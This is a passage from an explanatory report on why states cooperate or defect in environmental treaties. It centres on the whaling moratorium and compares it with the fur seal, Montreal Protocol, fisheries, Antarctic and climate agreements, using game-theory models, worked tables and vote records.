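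The whaling states also argue that some stocks can sustain hunting. In *Opening Statement Of Japans Minoru Morimoto To IWC* (2001), Japan's commissioner told members that they could adopt their own scientists' cautious method of setting quotas or keep delaying "for emotional and political reasons". The argument is strong for some whales, such as the 105,000 or so minkes of the northeastern Atlantic. *Can cap-and-trade break whaling gridlock?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, takes no side on whether whaling is wrong but calls the moratorium increasingly hard to justify on scientific grounds.

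The whaling states add that the 1982 ban never rested on the Scientific Committee's advice. This claim has some support, because scientific doubt and moral disagreement both lay behind the vote. Antigua and Barbuda, which has no whaling industry, complained in 2024 that members had never finished the review they promised when they adopted the ban.

Governments also defend whaling as a source of food. In 2026 Norway's fisheries minister called whale meat "healthy and local food", ORCA reports. That is a weak argument in a country where only 2% of people eat it often.

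### The case against them

Opponents point out that the early commission routinely set quotas the whales could not sustain. Hurd notes that some were too high for the whalers to fill. Soviet crews ignored even those quotas. In 2024 the European Union's members proposed a resolution partly because Norway and Iceland were hunting at levels "less conservative" than the commission accepts, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

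Uncertainty is another objection. In 2006 Australian senator Campbell said his country would oppose designing any scheme for commercial hunting because the science was flawed and the whales were threatened, according to Scoop's *Aust.: Whales, International Whaling Commission*. His argument is too sweeping for minkes in the northeastern Atlantic. A better argument is that ships, fishing nets and a warming sea already kill or weaken whales, so a catch that looks safe today may not be safe in thirty years.

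Many opponents of whaling would object even if the science were perfect. They think killing whales is cruel, however large the stock is, and they value the living animals. Humane Society International argues that most former whaling nations moved into whale watching without economic distress. This shows that countries can do without whaling, but not that whale watching needs a worldwide ban. A hunt for a few hundred minkes far from tour boats might cost their operators very little.

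### How to tell the difference

Under the ban, a free rider and a state that wants a different treaty behave alike, because both prefer hunting to holding back. They differ in how they respond to a proposed rule for everybody. A free rider votes to keep its rivals bound, as Soviet delegates did in the 1950s when they argued for low limits that their own fleets ignored.

In 2018 Japan proposed a package called the "Way Forward", under which a new committee would recommend catch limits for stocks that the Scientific Committee judged healthy, and any member could hunt within those limits. Japan also wanted to let a simple majority change the rules, instead of the required three-quarters. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27.

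Japan would have given up little under the offer, since few other countries want to hunt whales. But Japan did not propose the voting change to get quotas immediately, since the 41 states against it would have outvoted it under a simple majority as well.

Norway is harder to classify. It mainly hunts a stock that no rival fleet was exploiting, so it gains little from other states' restraint and isn't strictly a free rider. It also has little need for a new treaty, because its objection already lets it set its own quota. Hurd describes the whaling states as fairly content with the present arrangement.

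The prisoner's dilemma in the ten-state example does not apply to a state that values whales only as a catch. Such a state may rank a complete ban as the worst outcome and a shared quota that protects its future catch as the best. Supporters of the ban cannot win it over by promising to comply with a ban it never wanted.

### What a whale is worth alive

Mazzanti's 1999 model gives weight to both sides. It starts from the rule for a single profit-seeking owner and adds the value people place on living whales.

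As before, *K* is the unhunted stock, *r* its fastest growth rate, *x* the number of whales and *i* the interest rate. Let *v* be the value that everyone together places on having one more living whale for a year, as a share of what a whaler earns by killing it, after costs. If both sides count equally, the best stock satisfies:

*r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) + *v* = *i*

The left side is what one more living whale brings in a year, through the growth of the stock and through people's pleasure that it exists. The right side is the interest on the money from killing it. Dividing by *r* and rearranging gives:

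*x* = (*K*/2) × (1 − *i*/*r* + *v*/*r*)

Mazzanti's printed solution has a stray factor in the interest term, but this version follows from the equation just before it.

Suppose that *K* is 100,000 whales, *r* is 4%, *i* is 2%, and a whaler earns $10,000 from each whale after costs.

| Yearly value of one living whale | *v* | Best stock | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 25,000 | 750 |
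| $100 | 1% | 37,500 | about 940 |
| $200 | 2% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| $300 | 3% | 62,500 | about 940 |
| $450 | 4.5% | 81,250 | about 610 |
| $600 or more | 6% or more | 100,000 | 0 |

Up to $200, a higher value for living whales increases both the stock and the long-run catch, because an impatient owner would otherwise keep the stock too small to sustain the largest catch. Above $200, a higher value increases the stock but reduces the long-run catch, so one side gains at the other's expense.

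A permanent ban is best only if a living whale is worth at least $600 a year. When the sea already holds as many whales as it can support, one more whale slows the stock's growth by 0.04 whales a year, a loss of $400. Leaving that whale alive also means losing $200 a year in interest.

If the stock starts below its best size, the best policy in the model is to stop hunting completely until it reaches that size. With these figures, a stock of 30,000 would need about 34 years to reach 62,500. The model can therefore justify a long moratorium followed by a limited hunt, which is roughly what the whaling states say members promised them in 1982.

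But Mazzanti also considers people who object to the killing itself, however many whales there are. Surveys of whale numbers could not settle that disagreement. If each death costs these people $5,000, the net gain from killing a whale falls from $10,000 to $5,000. The $300 a year that a living whale is worth then rises from 3% to 6% of that gain, and the best catch drops from 940 to zero.

Nobody knows the true figures, because a whale's survival has no market price. The model also assumes that the hundred-thousandth whale is worth as much as the thousandth. If people care less about each extra whale once a species is safe, the case for allowing some hunting is stronger than the table suggests.

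### Why the ban is unstable without payments

Mazzanti uses the mathematician John Nash's standard theory of bargaining, in which the outcome depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. A side with a better fallback can hold out for a better deal.

Suppose whaling earns one state $10 million a year but costs other states $25 million because they value living whales. If the others credibly threaten trade sanctions that would cost it $12 million, whaling would leave the state $2 million worse off, so it accepts a ban. If the threat stops being credible, the state gains $10 million by whaling again. Mazzanti thought the threat had lost its credibility by the 1990s, when Iceland left the commission and Norway resumed its hunt.

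Payments to the whaling states could make the ban last. Any sum between $10 million and $25 million would leave both sides better off than a hunt. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the payment would be $17.5 million, which splits the $15 million gain equally. If the hunt cost the other states only $6 million, they would not pay enough to stop it, and Mazzanti would say that it should continue.

Votes measure these values badly, because a member that cares a little counts as much as one that cares a lot. Mazzanti estimated that the whaling states had about 15% of the bargaining weight, roughly their share of the membership. In the worked example, those weights would lead members to choose a permanent ban once a living whale was worth about $106 a year, rather than $600.

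The paper predicted that the balance would keep shifting towards the whalers. Iceland resumed commercial whaling and Japan left the International Whaling Commission, yet the yearly catch fell by more than half between 2005 and 2023. Mazzanti's model holds the price of whale meat constant, but weak demand has probably done more to limit the hunt than any bargain.

A government that pays a whaling state to stop seems to concede that the state had a right to hunt, and whaling states might exaggerate their hunting plans to get more money. Mazzanti suggests contracts of five to ten years, with a separate bargain for each species or stock, so that both sides have a reason to keep their word and can adjust the terms.

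The opponents of whaling also have a free-rider problem among themselves, since each would rather let another pay. When Mazzanti wrote, they were refusing to pay even for monitoring, arguing that whalers should bear the cost.

### A formula that members never used

The commission came closest to a shared rule with the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for safe catches that it accepted in 1994. The formula uses only the history of catches and regular estimates of whale numbers, and it allows no hunting of a stock below 54% of its unhunted size.

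In the worked example, the commission's target of 72% would mean 72,000 whales, while the profit-seeking owner would keep 25,000. Mazzanti complains that the formula ignores the value of living whales, but its caution has much the same effect as including that value. A stock of 72,000 would be best if a living whale were worth about $380 a year.

Members still had to agree on inspectors and observers for the Revised Management Scheme. After the Soviet fraud, few governments would have accepted quotas without such a scheme. By 2007 the talks were deadlocked.

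Both sides preferred the deadlock, their fallback in Nash's terms, to the likely compromise. Governments that opposed all whaling kept a catch limit of zero for as long as the talks went on, so they had little reason to finish them. Norway could hunt without international inspectors, and Japan could hunt under its research permits.

### The deal that failed in 2010

Members tried again between 2008 and 2010. According to NewsInEnglish.no, their draft would have allowed limited hunting under international control for ten years, after which they would negotiate a new agreement. Opponents of whaling would have had to accept legal quotas above zero. The whaling states would have had to catch fewer whales, give up their objections and reservations, and accept a sanctuary in the South Atlantic. The Obama administration supported a compromise of this kind.

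The talks collapsed in Agadir, Morocco, in June 2010. Japan said it had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but that other members insisted on a date for ending the hunt. Norway's whaling lobby rejected limits on its catch, while anti-whaling campaigners wanted an enforceable ban after the ten-year period.

Hurd thinks the negotiators wrongly assumed that opponents of whaling would welcome a deal under which fewer whales died. Many campaigners cared more about keeping commercial whaling illegal, and they turned down a smaller hunt because it would have been lawful. A compromise on quotas couldn't settle a disagreement about whether commercial whaling should be legal at all.

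There was also a practical reason to insist on a catch limit of zero. Any higher limit can turn every meeting into a fight about raising it, as happened in the 1950s.

Rejecting the deal did less harm than its supporters feared, though nobody in Agadir could have counted on that. The deal would have allowed Japan to kill 200 Antarctic whales in 2020, but Japan killed none because it had ended that hunt when it left the convention.

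### Quotas for sale

In 2012 the economist Christopher Costello and colleagues proposed in the journal *Nature* that members create whaling quotas that anyone could buy and sell. Whalers could use their quotas, and conservationists could buy quotas and leave them unused. Each whale would then go to whoever valued it more, and quota prices would provide estimates of those values, which are only assumed in Mazzanti's model.

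The Legal Planet post argued that this was unlikely to break the deadlock. People who think whaling is wrong would not accept it just because they could outbid the whalers. The post noted that abolitionists who bought slaves to free them still opposed slavery. Whaling states were also unlikely to give part of the quota to countries that had never hunted whales.

Free riding would also be a problem in a market for whaling quotas. In the ten-state example, suppose a state would sell its quota for 3.5 units, the amount it loses by holding back. The whales saved would be worth 10 units to the group but only 1 to each state, so no state would buy the quota by itself. Campaign groups could collect money from many donors, but each donor would be tempted to let others pay. A market would therefore tend to undervalue living whales.

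### Recruiting votes

Because no bargain succeeded, both camps competed for votes. Under the three-quarters rule, each side needs only slightly more than a quarter of the votes to block the other.

Countries without whalers had joined before the 1982 vote, and the whaling states later recruited members of their own. By June 2006 the whaling states and their recruits could win a simple majority (*Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a press release from campaign groups on Scoop). Members adopted the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration, proposed by Japan and others, which committed them to "normalizing the functions of the IWC", meaning a return to managing whaling. Still, at the same meeting members rejected Japan's requests to abolish the Southern Ocean Sanctuary and to let coastal towns catch 150 minkes a year. Japan then invited every member to a conference on normalization in Tokyo,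 and 35 countries came.

By 2018 the majority had shifted, and members adopted the Florianópolis Declaration. They reaffirmed the moratorium, called killing whales for research unnecessary, and accepted responsibility for restoring whale populations to pre-industrial levels. In Mazzanti's model, a stock returns to that level only if nobody hunts it, so the declaration amounted to permanently rejecting commercial whaling, even of abundant species.

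| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Florianópolis Declaration | 40 | 27 | 4 | 60% | Adopted |
| 2018 | Japan's "Way Forward" | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% | Rejected |
| 2024 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 3 | 74% | Rejected, one vote short |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the moratorium | 37 | 12 | 8 | 76% | Adopted |

Declarations and resolutions need only a simple majority and are not binding, whereas the sanctuary would have been binding. The 2024 figures come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024).

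The whaling side's vote fell by about half between the 2018 and 2024 meetings. Japan had left, but attendance also mattered. Several delegates from developing countries, including the commission's chairman, Amadou Telivel Diallo of Guinea, had trouble getting visas for the 2024 meeting in Peru. In 2018, sixteen members could not vote because they had not paid their dues.

Campaigners accuse Japan of buying votes with aid. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* reports that Antigua and Barbuda's own commissioner put Japanese assistance at more than $200 million over two decades, and that a 2026 poll found most of the country's citizens opposed commercial whaling. At the 2024 meeting, an environmental group from Benin said societies in West and Central Africa had no tradition of hunting whales, although several governments there vote with the whaling countries.

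This evidence shows a motive, but not that aid decided the votes. Japan may give money to governments that already agree with it. A small fishing country may also fear that campaigners who can close a hunt of abundant whales will try to close fisheries too. Antigua and Barbuda kept pressing for whaling after Japan had left the commission, which fits either explanation.

Hurd notes that the United States also offered whaling states strong incentives to stop. European Union members coordinate their votes, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) set out a common position for the meetings of 2026, 2028 and 2030.

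### Hobart, 2026

The commission's members met in Hobart, Australia, from late September to 2 October 2026, forty years after the moratorium took effect. Antigua and Barbuda brought its third proposal in four years to reopen the question of commercial whaling. The earlier ones named the moratorium in their titles, but this one referred to the "sustainable use" of whales. According to ORCA's *Whales at a Crossroads*, it would have set up a task force to revisit how the commission calculates commercial quotas. It would not by itself have allowed any hunting.

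The sponsors needed only a simple majority, but they faced broad opposition and the resolution never came to a vote. OceanCare's *IWC70* reports that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block an increase in the commission's budget.

The other camp also failed to pass its main proposal. The South Atlantic sanctuary, which Brazil and its neighbours have sought since 1998, fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). Finland and Luxembourg supported it but sent nobody to Hobart, though their two votes would not have been enough.

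At the 2024 meeting, Norway called the sanctuary redundant because the moratorium already covers those waters and nobody plans to hunt there. Opponents still had a reason to vote against it, because if members ever lifted the moratorium, the sanctuary would stay closed to whaling until three-quarters of them voted to open it.

An attempt to protect smaller species also failed. The moratorium does not cover dolphins and small whales, and Switzerland withdrew a resolution against hunting them on the third day of the meeting, Kämmerer (2026) reports in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*. According to Alberts, members did approve resolutions on stranded whales, on collisions with ships, and on the trade in fish bladders, whose suppliers use nets that also drown dolphins.

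## How have other treaties kept reluctant states in?

The whaling convention lets a member that dislikes a rule object to it or leave, and offers no reward for staying. Other treaties have tried paying reluctant states, cutting off their trade or giving them a veto.

### A share of the skins

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore to breed on a few islands. About four-fifths of them bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States had bought from Russia as part of Alaska. Russia and Japan owned smaller breeding islands. But boats of any nation could hunt the seals in the open ocean, and Canadian and Japanese crews did so on a large scale.

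Hunting fur seals at sea was wasteful. Crews lost many of the seals they shot, and a nursing pup starved if they killed its mother, as Bower (1945) explains in *The Fur-Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, Alaska*. Sealers on land could pick out young males. One bull often had forty cows, so they could kill many males without reducing the number of births. The companies that leased the Pribilofs from the American government took about 1,977,000 skins between 1870 and 1890, but only 343,000 in the next twenty years. Bower blames the hunt at sea for the decline, but according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, the companies were also at fault because they killed females and immature animals on the islands.

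The United States first tried to close the eastern Bering Sea to foreign sealers, but an international tribunal ruled in 1893 that it had no right to do so. In 1897 the United States agreed on a ban with Japan and Russia in the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. The ban never took effect because Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign relations, also had to join and did not.

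The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, signed *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911), which banned sealing at sea across the North Pacific except by indigenous hunters in canoes. In return, the United States and Russia each promised to give 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan promised each of the other three 10% of the skins from its own small herd. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, which it would recover by keeping some of their share of the skins.

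Any member's navy could seize a ship caught sealing, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members closed their ports to sealers and banned imports of skins that lacked an official mark. London was then the world's main sealskin market, so a country outside the treaty would have struggled to sell its catch. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* counts this obstacle to newcomers among the five ingredients of the treaty's success. The others are the ban on sealing at sea, the sharing of the catch, the means of keeping states in, and the means of making them comply.

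The exit clause may have helped as well. After fifteen years, any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving a year's notice. A government considering leaving therefore could not expect the other three to keep sparing seals. In the standard model of treaties, the expectation that one state's exit will end the others' cooperation is enough to hold all ten states together.

| Year | Skins taken on the Pribilofs | Seals in the herd |
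|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 12,138 | 124,000 |
| 1912 | 3,191 | 216,000 |
| 1920 | 26,648 | 553,000 |
| 1930 | 42,500 | 1,045,000 |
| 1940 | 65,263 | about 2,190,000 |

These are Bower's figures. Fur seals bear one pup a year, so the herd could not have grown by three-quarters between 1911 and 1912, and the government had probably undercounted it before. NOAA Fisheries gives the 1912 figure as the herd's lowest point and puts the later peak at about 2.2 million. Even from that 1912 figure, the herd grew tenfold in about thirty years, partly because the United States stopped commercial killing on the islands for the first five years.

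Everyone gained from the larger herd. Under the agreed shares, Canada and Japan were each due about 9,800 of the skins taken in 1940. The United States could keep about 45,700, nearly four times its entire 1911 catch.

Japan nevertheless gave notice on 23 October 1940. In a note that the American ambassador, Grew (1940), cabled to Washington, it proposed a new agreement that would allow sealing at sea, end the sharing of skins and set the number of seals in the whole North Pacific at 850,000. Japan complained that the growing herds were damaging its fisheries. The following June, Grew suggested that Japan might also want profits, or revenge for the American decision to end a trade treaty. But he pointed out that Japan had complained about the damage to its fisheries for many years, and that its sealers would not earn much without American buyers.

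The complaint was probably at least partly sincere. The 15% share compensated Japan for giving up its hunt at sea, but not for the fish that ten times as many seals would eat, so Japan's losses grew as the treaty succeeded.

The treaty ended in October 1941. The United States and Canada protected the eastern herd under a separate deal that gave Canada 20% of the skins, and the four countries signed a new treaty in 1957 (Roppel 1984, *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981*). That treaty lapsed in 1984.

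Whales would be harder to divide in this way. They don't come ashore on an island that one state owns, so no single state controls the catch and can give the others part of it. The moratorium also leaves no commercial catch to share.

### Joining to keep trading

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could enjoy the protection and also take over the business that members' factories gave up. Members therefore banned trade in these chemicals with non-members.

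Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on one of Barrett's later papers, shows how such a ban changes the payoffs. If the ten states in the earlier example also trade with one another, and members refuse to trade with outsiders, each state loses 0.6 units for every trading partner on the other side.

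| Other states that have joined | A state gets by joining | A state gets by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.9 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

Without the trade ban, a state always does 2.5 better by staying out. With the ban, it does better by joining once seven others have. The ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where every state joins and one where none does.

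A minimum participation rule, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of states have joined, can lead the group to the better outcome. If a treaty among the ten states needs eight members, the first seven risk nothing by signing early. The eighth gets 3.3 by signing and nothing by refusing. The last two then join because they would otherwise lose most of their trade.

The rule achieves less without a trade ban. Eight states would still sign, and each would get 4.5. But one of them could then leave and get 7, because the other seven would still gain by continuing to cooperate.

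| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1897 | Britain | Never |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 states with 55% of the world's emissions | November 2016 |

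Such a rule can also give one state great bargaining power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for supporting Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the treaty that autumn.

The threat of losing trade also helped keep members compliant. According to Barrett, when Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and that was enough to make it comply. He thought the trade ban probably broke world trade rules, but by 1999 no country had complained.

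### Paying for the phase-out

The trade ban alone might have forced poorer countries into a treaty they could not afford, so these countries got more time and money. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol* as later amended, rich countries had to stop using a second group of CFCs by 1996, but until 2003 their factories could still produce up to 15% of their 1989 output to meet the basic needs of developing countries.

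The treaty deals with HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, in a similar way. Most rich countries had to cut their HFC use to 60% of a baseline from 2024, but members could decide to let a particular country cut to 65% of a more generous baseline from 2025. A reluctant state can get easier terms only if the other members agree, whereas an objector under the whaling convention can exempt itself without their agreement.

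The money for poorer countries comes from a Multilateral Fund. Barrett argues that these payments moved the cooperation problem without removing it. Rich countries no longer had to be pushed to cut their own emissions, but they had to be persuaded to pay for other countries' cuts.

The treaty's latest meeting, held in Kigali in November 2026, supports this view. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The secretariat calls this adequate, though it is less than 60% of the panel's lowest estimate.

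The Montreal Protocol's overall record is still far better than that of any fisheries agreement. Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol's worst known case of cheating came to light in 2018, when scientists led by Stephen Montzka at NOAA reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once a common ingredient of insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Production should have stopped worldwide by 2010. Investigators found Chinese foam makers using the chemical openly, and measurements from South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their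 level before the rise.

The other members of the Montreal Protocol did not have to cut off trade with China to get it to act against illegal CFC-11 production. Once outsiders could show where the gas came from, the Chinese government had a treaty commitment to defend and little to gain from protecting a few small firms. Soviet whalers, by contrast, hid their catch for decades, partly because nobody could count dead whales from a distance.

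This method works only where there are instruments. At Kigali, members again discussed new monitoring stations for regions that have few, mostly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product. The amount in the air still doesn't match what countries report.

### Objecting to a fishing quota

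Fisheries organisations have usually relied on opt-outs. Under NAFO, which regulates fishing in the northwest Atlantic, a member could object to a quota within sixty days and was then free to ignore it, much as in the whaling commission. After Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, the Community used this right repeatedly and set larger quotas for its own boats.

The worst clash was over turbot, also known as Greenland halibut. For 1995 NAFO set a total limit of 27,000 tonnes and gave the European Union about 3,400. The Union objected and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. Its boats could lawfully catch that much, although it was more than two-thirds of the total limit.

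On 9 March 1995, Canadian officers fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, and seized it outside Canada's 200-mile zone. They found undersized fish and a net with illegally small mesh. Canada had closed its own cod fishery three years before the seizure, putting tens of thousands of people out of work. Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice. The judges ruled in 1998 that they could not hear the case, because Canada had excluded such disputes from the court's jurisdiction ten months before it seized the trawler.

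Canada and the European Union settled in April 1995. European boats got a larger quota than NAFO had voted for them, and members agreed to put an observer on every vessel. Canada had broken the usual rule that only a ship's own state may arrest it on the high seas, and it gained much better inspection. But few countries could do the same, and the method worked partly because the fishing grounds were close to the Canadian coast.

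A newer body, the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, allows objections but limits them. A member must show that a decision unjustifiably discriminates against it, or breaks the organisation's convention or other international law. It must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect. A panel of experts then reviews the case. If the panel finds no good grounds for the objection, the member must accept the rule or start formal dispute proceedings.

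Russia objected in 2013 after members gave it no share of the jack mackerel catch. The panel agreed that this discriminated against Russia but rejected the quota Russia had set for itself. It suggested that Russian boats could fish once it was clear that other members would not catch the full limit. In 2018 Ecuador objected to its share of the same fishery, and the panel rejected its complaint.

Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium would probably have failed such a test. Norway might have argued that a ban on hunting an abundant stock ignored the convention's requirement to rely on science. But it would also have had to propose an alternative with the same effect as a ban, which would have ruled out any commercial hunt.

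### One vote against

The commission that manages marine life around Antarctica makes its main decisions by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Members can also opt out of measures after adopting them, but they seldom need to.

In October 2026 the commission ended its annual meeting in Hobart without agreeing on new marine reserves or new rules for krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. Talks had failed for ten years in a row, according to the campaign group Antarctica2030, cited in Heilprin (2026), *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*. Members last succeeded in 2016, when they agreed on a large reserve in the Ross Sea. They had limited it to 35 years and allowed some krill fishing in part of it, partly to win over China and Russia.

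A veto can also end existing rules that need renewing. The commission had a temporary rule that divided the krill limit for the southwest Atlantic among four areas, so that boats would not all fish near the same penguin colonies. In 2024 members could not agree to extend it, and it lapsed. The next season the fleet reached the limit of 620,000 tonnes by the start of August, and the fishery closed early for the first time.

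The overall limit survived because it had no end date, which shows how much the starting point matters under consensus. The whaling commission's three-quarters rule similarly protects the moratorium, which has no end date, and blocks the South Atlantic sanctuary, which would be new.

Barrett contrasts treaties that require a lot of a few states with consensus treaties that require a little of every state. He argues that the second kind may be better for problems such as climate change, where the total cost falls as more countries take part. A modest cut by every country can be much cheaper than a deep cut by a few, because each country starts with its easiest savings. The cost of a marine reserve doesn't fall in this way.

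### Leaving a climate treaty

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 6% below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. By 2009 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. Canada could have met its target by buying emission credits from other countries, which its environment minister said would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011 he announced that Canada would leave the protocol, and it left a year later, before anyone could judge whether it had complied.

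Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make a larger cut in the next period, but only if it stayed in the treaty and accepted another target. Canada therefore faced no penalty under the treaty for leaving. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but refused targets for the second period.

In 1999 Barrett criticised Kyoto's negotiators for focusing on emission limits and neglecting enforcement. He warned that the treaty might never take effect or might not last. It did take effect, but Canada later withdrew, which bore out his second warning.

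The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Even so, the United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The cost of cutting emissions can't fully explain these exits, since the country could have stayed and done as little as it liked. Promising to leave also let a president show voters that he rejected the policy.

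No other country followed the first American exit from the Paris Agreement. The second did not stop most members from submitting new climate targets, which had been due in February 2025. By 18 November 2026, 167 had submitted them, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft Text* (2026), a proposed decision for that month's climate conference in Antalya. Delegates did not reach the consensus needed to adopt it.

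In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, UN climate chief Stiell (2026) says that without international climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges. He adds that more than 90% of new renewable power projects are cheaper than fossil fuels. Falling prices would presumably have lowered projected warming somewhat even without that cooperation, although government support helped bring those prices down.

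The departure of the United States has weakened the Paris Agreement without breaking it up, much as happened with the whaling moratorium when a large state left. Other members may stay because the agreement requires so little of them. A country that wants to retaliate against the United States by doing less can do so without leaving.

### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club that would work more like the Montreal Protocol. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions. To make staying outside expensive, they would also put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into each product.

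Nordhaus simulated the club with the world divided into fifteen regions and found that no effective club was stable without tariffs. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was too small, because joining cost much more. The club therefore works best for moderate cuts.

The tariff would also be a more credible threat than the bans on fish imports that the United States threatened over whaling, because club members could profit from imposing it. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers.

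A club that imposes tariffs on outsiders depends on them not retaliating. If they answered with tariffs, members could lose as well, and a club that began without several of the biggest economies might lose the most. The club's tariffs would also break current trade rules, which forbid countries to charge different trading partners different rates, so the club would need to change those rules or find a way around them.

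Barrett also pointed out that the Montreal ban covers a short list of chemicals, while almost everything people make causes greenhouse gas emissions. He doubted that anyone could calculate the emissions behind every traded good, and feared that governments would damage the trade system if they tried. Nordhaus's flat tariff avoids this calculation. The European Union attempts it for a few products, such as steel, cement and aluminium, and has applied its carbon charge to imports of them since January 2026.

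The European charge taxes the carbon in a product and does not punish a country for staying outside a treaty, so it is not a club. The economists Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour compared the two approaches in 2025. They found that taxes on the carbon in imports would do little to reduce world emissions, but that Nordhaus's penalties could achieve between a third and two-thirds of the ideal cut, depending on which countries started the club.

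Cai and colleagues, whose 2026 model also compares penalties for outsiders with benefits for members, are less hopeful that a club would last. They add the risk of a tipping point, an abrupt change in the climate that greatly increases the damage. This risk leads regions to cut emissions as a precaution, but it also makes free riding more tempting. In their simulations the second effect is larger, so total emissions rise and the stable club shrinks. To keep every region in, members would need a higher rate of penalty than of benefit.

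These results come from models in which governments calculate their gains correctly and carry out their plans. Existing clubs are much weaker. Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, for example, coordinate promises to phase out coal power, but outsiders face no penalty for refusing. Another objection is that a tariff would be unfair to poor countries that have done little to cause the problem. A club that included them would probably need a fund like Montreal's, and members would have to agree on who pays, an issue that also arose in the Kigali talks.

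### Opting out, blocking or leaving

A treaty's designers can let a reluctant state opt out, let it veto the rule, or insist on the rule and risk losing the state. The ten-state example shows roughly how the first two options compare. Suppose one state refuses to accept more than a quarter of the restraint that the other nine want. If it has a veto, all ten accept only that quarter and together gain 16.25 units. If it can opt out, the other nine accept full restraint and the ten together gain 58.5 units. Even if five more states opted out, the restraint of the remaining four would bring the group 26 units.

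An opt-out is less attractive when the state that uses it catches what the others spare. If the defector undid about 47% of the others' restraint, the group would do no better than under the veto, leaving aside what the defector earns from its extra catch. This may be why members of the whaling commission have tolerated Norway's objection, while Canada sent armed officers after the *Estai*. Norway mainly hunts a stock that no other fleet was exploiting, whereas the Spanish boats were fishing a stock that Canadian boats also depended on.

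A state that leaves a treaty does the same damage as one that opts out, and the other members also lose its reports, its dues and any chance to inspect its boats. But it can no longer vote against them. The whaling commission's pro-whaling bloc was much weaker in 2024 than in 2018, partly because Japan had left.

When members of the Montreal Protocol tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, no state can veto the change or opt out of it. Members try for consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the rich members and most of the poor ones can bind everyone. A state that objects must comply or leave the treaty, and if it leaves, it faces the trade ban and loses any money it was getting from the fund.

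This rule would not have had the same results at the whaling commission in 1982. The commission had no trade ban of its own and no fund, so a member that left would have lost little apart from its vote. Norway and Japan would probably have left at once, and there would then have been no Japanese objection for the United States to bargain over when it pressed Japan to accept the moratorium.

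## What do experiments show about groups in which a few do not cooperate?

Treaties differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature kept a reluctant state in. Economists can pay volunteers to play a game with similar incentives and change one rule at a time. Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone.

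### Giving to a common pot

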